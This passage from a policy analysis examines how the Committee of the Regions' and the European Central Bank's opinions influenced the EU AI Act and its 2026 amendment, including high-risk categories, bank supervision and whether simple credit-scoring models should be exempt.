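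The legislators kept the word "evaluate" in point 5(a) of Annex III, limited the entry to "essential" benefits and services, and made clear that it includes healthcare. Article 6(3) reflects part of the CoR's concern by exempting Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare for an assessment. Software that checks whether a form is complete could qualify, but the ranking software could not, because systems that profile people are always high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but the final law does not guarantee human involvement in every decision on benefits.

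### Elections, digital networks and collective lawsuits

The CoR asked why AI used in elections was not on the high-risk list. Parliament included such a category in its position, and point 8(b) of Annex III now covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign, such as software for scheduling volunteers.

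The CoR also wanted to add telecommunications and internet infrastructure, as the EESC did. Point 2 now covers "critical digital infrastructure", but only where the AI serves as a safety component. The right to an explanation and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights do not apply to this category.

One request matches the final law exactly. The CoR wanted consumer organisations to be able to enforce the AI Act through the EU directive on representative actions, which lets them sue companies on behalf of many consumers. Article 110 allows this by adding the Act to Annex I of the directive. Even this match is weak evidence of influence, because EU legislators often add new laws to that annex, as they did with the Digital Services Act in 2022. The directive applies to traders, so a consumer organisation could use it against a bank but probably not against a municipality that wrongly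 refuses benefits. According to the EU's 2026 amendment, Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026, but the main duties for Annex III systems cannot be enforced this way until they apply in December 2027.

### The cost of certification

The CoR feared that paperwork would discourage small companies and local authorities from using AI. It cited the Commission-supported *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which estimated that certifying a system would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or about 10 to 14 per cent of development costs. At those percentages, an average system would cost about €165,000 to develop.

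The estimate is a poor guide to what a municipality would pay. It covers certification, but the proposal let providers assess nearly all Annex III systems themselves. Where certification was necessary, the provider would pay for it and could spread the cost over its customers. If 100 municipalities bought the same system, the cost would be €168 to €230 each. A municipality that developed its own system would bear the full cost, but the CoR noted that private companies design the vast majority of these systems.

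Local authorities would also have to spend time on their duties as users, which the estimate does not include. The ethical assessment the CoR asked for would have added to that work, and the opinion gives no estimate of its cost.

### The CoR's own account, and its later opinions

The CoR's factsheet on the opinion, *En europæisk tilgang til kunstig intelligens forordning om kunstig intelligens*, has a Danish title but is mostly in English. It gives little evidence of the opinion's impact. It cites the rapporteur of Parliament's special committee on AI, who had acknowledged the importance of issues such as digital infrastructure and skills. But that committee did not lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, and many others were also calling for better infrastructure and skills. According to the factsheet, "work still needs to be done" to let regions and cities take part in monitoring AI systems.

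The wording of the law is no stronger evidence of the CoR's influence. The CoR wanted to define AI as software "combined with social practices, identity and culture", an unusual phrase that would be easy to trace, but the final definition contains nothing like it. The final ban on social scoring does cover "groups of persons", words that the CoR had proposed adding. But the Commission's version already referred to the treatment of whole groups, so the legislators could have added these words without the CoR's suggestion.

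In later opinions, the CoR largely moved from asking for powers to asking for help. Its opinion *Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2024), drafted by Alberto Cirio, the president of Piedmont, welcomes the AI Act and asks for guidelines for local and regional governments. It proposes an observatory to collect data on local AI use, and a European certification system for AI tools in public administration. In 2021 the CoR had worried about the cost of certification, but a certificate would spare small municipalities from judging for themselves whether a product is legal.

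The CoR repeated the request for certification in December 2025. The European Committee of the Regions' *AI Continent Action Plan* (2026) also asks for practical toolkits and a greater role for the CoR in monitoring AI. It cites a survey in which 86 per cent of local and regional representatives reported only limited use of AI, such as pilots or unsystematic use by individual employees. Neither opinion repeats the demands for local enforcement tasks or invitations to the AI Board.

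The CoR continued in this direction in its opinion on the Digital Omnibus of 7 May 2026. It called for simpler rules, standard templates, training and a dedicated AI fund, according to its press release *Regions and cities call for clearer EU digital rules*. The opinion came too late to shape the main compromise on the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on the same day, according to the law firm Noerr.

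## What the European Central Bank asked for

The ECB approached the proposal as a bank supervisor. In opinion CON/2021/40, it welcomed common rules on AI but asked not to be responsible for enforcing them, and asked that banks' simplest credit-scoring models be exempt from the high-risk requirements. The AI Act of 2024 largely met the first request but not the second, which the ECB repeated in a broader form in 2026.

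### Who supervises a bank's AI

The proposal put financial supervisors in charge of market surveillance, which would have given the ECB that job for the largest banks in the euro area. But it took its enforcement rules from Regulation 2019/1020, on product checks, which defines a market surveillance authority as one that a member state designates for its own territory. The proposal therefore left unclear whether the ECB would be a market surveillance authority.

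The European Central Bank argued that its mandate did not cover market surveillance. Its supervisory powers rest on Article 127(6) of the treaty, which lets the Council, by unanimous vote, give it tasks in the prudential supervision of banks. A prudential supervisor checks whether a bank manages its risks and can survive its losses, whereas market surveillance protects the people an AI system affects. If a bank's software wrongly rejected every applicant over 60, the applicants would suffer but the bank might stay sound, so a supervisor concerned only with soundness would have little reason to step in.

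The AI Act could not easily give the ECB the market surveillance task it lacked, because Parliament and the Council were passing the Act as single-market law and not under Article 127(6). The ECB therefore wanted the text to state "unambiguously" that it had no market surveillance role. It suggested that the Act refer to competent authorities as defined in banking law, without naming the ECB. It did not object to national bank supervisors carrying out market surveillance, since they already know the banks and have powers to investigate them.

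The legislators accepted the substance of the ECB's request. In the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, Article 74(6) makes the "relevant national authority" for financial supervision responsible for high-risk AI in financial services. Article 74(7) lets a member state choose another authority. Recital 158 no longer lists the ECB among the enforcers and refers to competent authorities "as defined in" several financial laws, the method the ECB had suggested. No article expressly excludes the ECB, but the word "national" has that effect. Article 74(7) also contains a provision the ECB had not requested in 2021, under which national authorities that supervise banks are to report to it anything they find that may matter for its own supervision.

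The timing suggests that the ECB's opinion could have influenced the Council's text. The Council's first compromise draft, which came before the opinion, did not change the rules on supervision and conformity assessment. The word "national" and the duty to report to the ECB appear in the position the Council agreed in December 2022, a year after the opinion. Governments could have noticed the legal problem themselves, but few besides the ECB had reason to ask for a recital in this form.

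The ECB also found a gap in the rules for software that a bank builds for its own use. Authorities could order a provider to withdraw a system from the market or recall it from customers, but a bank does not market an in-house scoring model or supply it to customers. The final definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling it, but still refers to systems "made available to deployers", so it does not clearly cover in-house software.

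### The yearly review of each bank

The proposal made the conformity assessment of banks' own credit-scoring systems part of the supervisory review and evaluation process. In this review, normally held every year, the supervisor examines a bank's business model, governance and risks, and decides how much capital the bank needs.

The ECB objected that much of the conformity assessment had little to do with a bank's soundness. It would involve checking a system's training data, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy, mainly to protect applicants from errors and bias. The timing was also a problem, because a bank carries out the assessment before it starts using a system, whereas the supervisor reviews what the bank has already done. The ECB was willing to consider the AI requirements in its review, but only where they concerned risks to the bank itself.

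Article 43 of the final law drops the link to the review. Banks assess their own credit-scoring systems, as most other providers of Annex III systems do. Recital 158 allows national authorities to build market surveillance into their existing supervisory procedures, and calls this surveillance "ex post", the term the ECB had used for its own review. The change solved the ECB's problem, but it also means no outside body has to examine a bank's scoring system before the bank uses it on applicants.

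The ECB also thought some requirements were too vague to supervise. It gave the example of the rule that training data be "free of errors and complete", which no large set of loan records could satisfy. Article 10 now requires this only "to the best extent possible".

### An EU authority and central bank independence

Because banks operate across borders, the ECB feared that national authorities would apply the rules differently. It invited the legislators to consider an independent EU authority for AI at a later stage, responsible for questions of health, safety and fundamental rights.

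The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, only partly meets the ECB's request. It belongs to the Commission, so it is not independent in the sense the ECB meant, and its original enforcement task concerned general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also gives it exclusive power over some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But Parliament and the Council excluded systems that financial institutions provide and that fall under Article 74(6). If a bank trained a general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring system on it, a national authority would still supervise the scoring system.

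The ECB also considered its own possible use of AI in monetary policy or payment systems. For such use, the proposal would have put the ECB under the European Data Protection Supervisor, while national authorities could have supervised the national central banks. The ECB accepted that its independence did not place it above EU law, but it understood such supervision to cover only the controls and governance of an AI system, without interfering in central banking decisions. The final law exempts the EU's Court of Justice from the supervisor's oversight when it acts as a court, but has no matching clause for central banks, which have to rely on the treaty's guarantee of their independence.

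### Simple credit-scoring models

The proposal defined AI so broadly that it covered ordinary statistics. A scorecard that a bank had used for decades would have become a high-risk AI system. The ECB proposed an exemption for linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of simple questions. The exemption would apply only if the bank used the method on its own rather than as part of a larger system, people supervised it, and it had only a minor impact on the assessment of a person's creditworthiness.

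An invented scorecard shows why such models seem harmless. Logistic regression adds up weighted factors to give the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8 (for a missed payment) − 0.5 (for a higher income)

An applicant with a missed payment and a higher income has log-odds of default of −2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.7. The formula 1 / (1 + e^1.7) converts this to a default risk of about 15 per cent. Without the missed payment, the log-odds are −2.5 and the risk is about 8 per cent.

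| Missed payment | Higher income | Log-odds | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | −2.5 | 8% |
| No | No | −2.0 | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | −1.7 | 15% |
| Yes | No | −1.2 | 23% |

A missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, whatever the applicant's income. If the bank refuses loans above a risk of 14 per cent, it can tell the applicant in the third row that they would have got the loan without the missed payment. In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment may depend on hundreds of other inputs, and nobody can find it by reading a list of weights.

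But a transparent model can still discriminate through its inputs. Suppose the bank adds 0.6 for living in a certain district because more borrowers there have defaulted. The risk for an applicant with no missed payments and a lower income rises from 12 to 20 per cent, and the bank refuses the loan. If most residents belong to an ethnic minority, the scorecard disadvantages that minority without using ethnicity. Someone reading the formula would see the 0.6 but not who lives in the district.

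This also happens with real loan data. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, yet a marginalised group received favourable outcomes at about two-thirds the rate of other applicants (a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67). Differences in actual defaults do not fully explain this, because the model also disadvantaged members of the group who were good risks. A neural network predicted defaults better but had a worse ratio, 0.58. These results, from a single lender, give the ECB some support, since the simple model was the fairer of the two, but they do not show that simplicity makes a model safe.

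The exemption was also hard to reconcile with the ECB's principle of "same activity, same risks, same supervision". Two banks could refuse the same applicant for the same reason and have different duties because one used a regression and the other a neural network. The condition of minor impact would have reduced this problem. Taken literally, it would have kept most scorecards that matter out of the exemption, because banks use them to decide who gets a loan.

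### How the AI Act treats credit scoring

The legislators did not adopt the exemption. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, whatever the technique. Its exception for AI used to detect financial fraud came from Parliament's position of June 2023. The ECB had mentioned that banks were developing AI to monitor payments and combat money laundering, but it had not asked for this exception.

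The proposal also exempted small providers that built a scoring system for their own use. The ECB wanted the Commission to clarify who would qualify, but the legislators removed the exemption instead.

According to Recital 58, credit scoring is on the list because a poor score can cut people off from housing, electricity and telecommunications as well as loans, and because scoring systems can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. These reasons apply to regression models as much as to neural networks.

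The final definition of AI is narrower than the one the ECB criticised, but the Council had started to narrow it before the opinion appeared. The definition in the presidency's draft of November 2021 covered only systems that infer how to reach their objectives.

The AI Act spares banks some double regulation. Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law also meets most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system. It must still comply separately on risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 26(5) has a similar rule for a bank's duty to monitor the AI systems it uses. The ECB had little influence on these rules, since the proposal already contained earlier versions and the ECB's opinion only welcomed them.

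### The second opinion, in 2026

The European Central Bank (2026) returned to both subjects in opinion CON/2026/10 of 13 March 2026, on the Digital Omnibus on AI. It restated that its mandate did not cover conformity assessments, detecting breaches or enforcement, but this time it wanted to help the authorities that do have those tasks.

Under Article 74(7) of the AI Act, information flows mainly from national authorities to the ECB. If the ECB's inspectors find that a bank has poor control over its scoring software, the Act gives them no clear legal basis for telling the market surveillance authority. The ECB asked for one, limited to what the authority needs to know and subject to professional secrecy. It wanted a similar arrangement for national bank supervisors. It also wanted the duty to report to apply where a member state has chosen a market surveillance authority that is not a bank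 supervisor.

Recital 58 states that the internal models banks use to calculate their capital requirements are not high-risk. But under banking law, banks are also expected to use these models when they approve loans, so the same estimate of default risk may serve both purposes. A market surveillance authority might want a bank to remove the borrower's district from its model because it disadvantages a minority, while the prudential supervisor might want to keep it because it improves the forecast. The ECB admitted that exchanging information would not fully resolve such conflicts.

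On credit scoring, the ECB now wanted an express exemption for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. It no longer asked to exempt decision trees, and it dropped the conditions of human supervision and minor impact. A scorecard that decided every loan a bank made could therefore have been exempt from the high-risk rules, unless it was part of a more complex system.

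The ECB gave two main reasons. First, a few stable parameters explain everything such a model does, so it lacks the "black-box" character that the high-risk rules are meant to address. Second, banks have long used these models under close prudential supervision, so further rules would add cost without reducing risk much. The first reason does not address the discrimination that recital 58 describes. The second conflicts with the ECB's own account of its mandate, since the ECB says in the same opinion that prudential supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review the AI Act's requirements. Their supervision may make a scorecard accurate and the bank safe, but it does not replace checking whether the scorecard treats applicants fairly.

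If there were an exemption, data protection, consumer credit and anti-discrimination law would still give borrowers some protection, but providers would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to look for bias. The 2026 amendment makes that duty easier to fulfil by setting out, in a new Article 4a, when providers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The article also allows lenders to do this for systems that are not high-risk, but does not require them to.

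### What the amendment and the guidelines changed

Parliament and the Council reached their deal on the Digital Omnibus about eight weeks after the ECB delivered its opinion, and they granted neither of its requests. The adopted text leaves Article 74, the definition of AI and Annex III unchanged, so it gives the ECB no new power to share information and does not expressly exempt regression models.

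The ABBL, Luxembourg's bankers' association, had pushed for an even broader exclusion that would remove linear and logistic regression from the law's definition of AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition partly support this view, because they exclude some long-established methods, including regression. But the passage concerns mathematical optimisation and does not clearly settle the status of a bank's scorecard, a point on which the ECB also asked for clarification.

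*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission was more than three months late when it published further guidance, in draft, on 19 May 2026. Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose decides whether it falls under Annex III. Human involvement has no effect, which undercuts one of the ECB's conditions from 2021. The purpose test also leaves little room for exempting a model because it is simple, since a scorecard's purpose makes it high-risk if it counts as AI at all.

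Point 5(b) of the draft also does not cover software that assesses only companies, even if the bank examines an owner who backs the company's loan.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

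In 2021 the ECB asked for the duties for credit scoring to be delayed until the Commission had adopted common specifications (technical rules that show how to comply), and it asked to be consulted on them. The Commission's 2025 proposal came close to the first request. As Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, explains, it linked the start date to the availability of standards and common specifications, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible date. Parliament and the Council removed the link and kept the date, so the duties will start whether or not the technical rules are ready. Article 41 requires the Commission to consult the AI Act's advisory forum, not the ECB, on common specifications.

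Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time, although the duty to tell customers about chatbots still applied from August. The ABBL had wanted to wait until August 2028. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, warns banks to test their scoring systems for bias now because retraining a model takes months.

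Some scorecards may have no deadline, because private systems already in use stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Banks regularly recalculate the weights using new repayment data, and the amendment does not specify whether this counts as a significant design change. Raising the weight for a missed payment from 0.8 to 0.9 probably would not count, but adding the applicant's district might.
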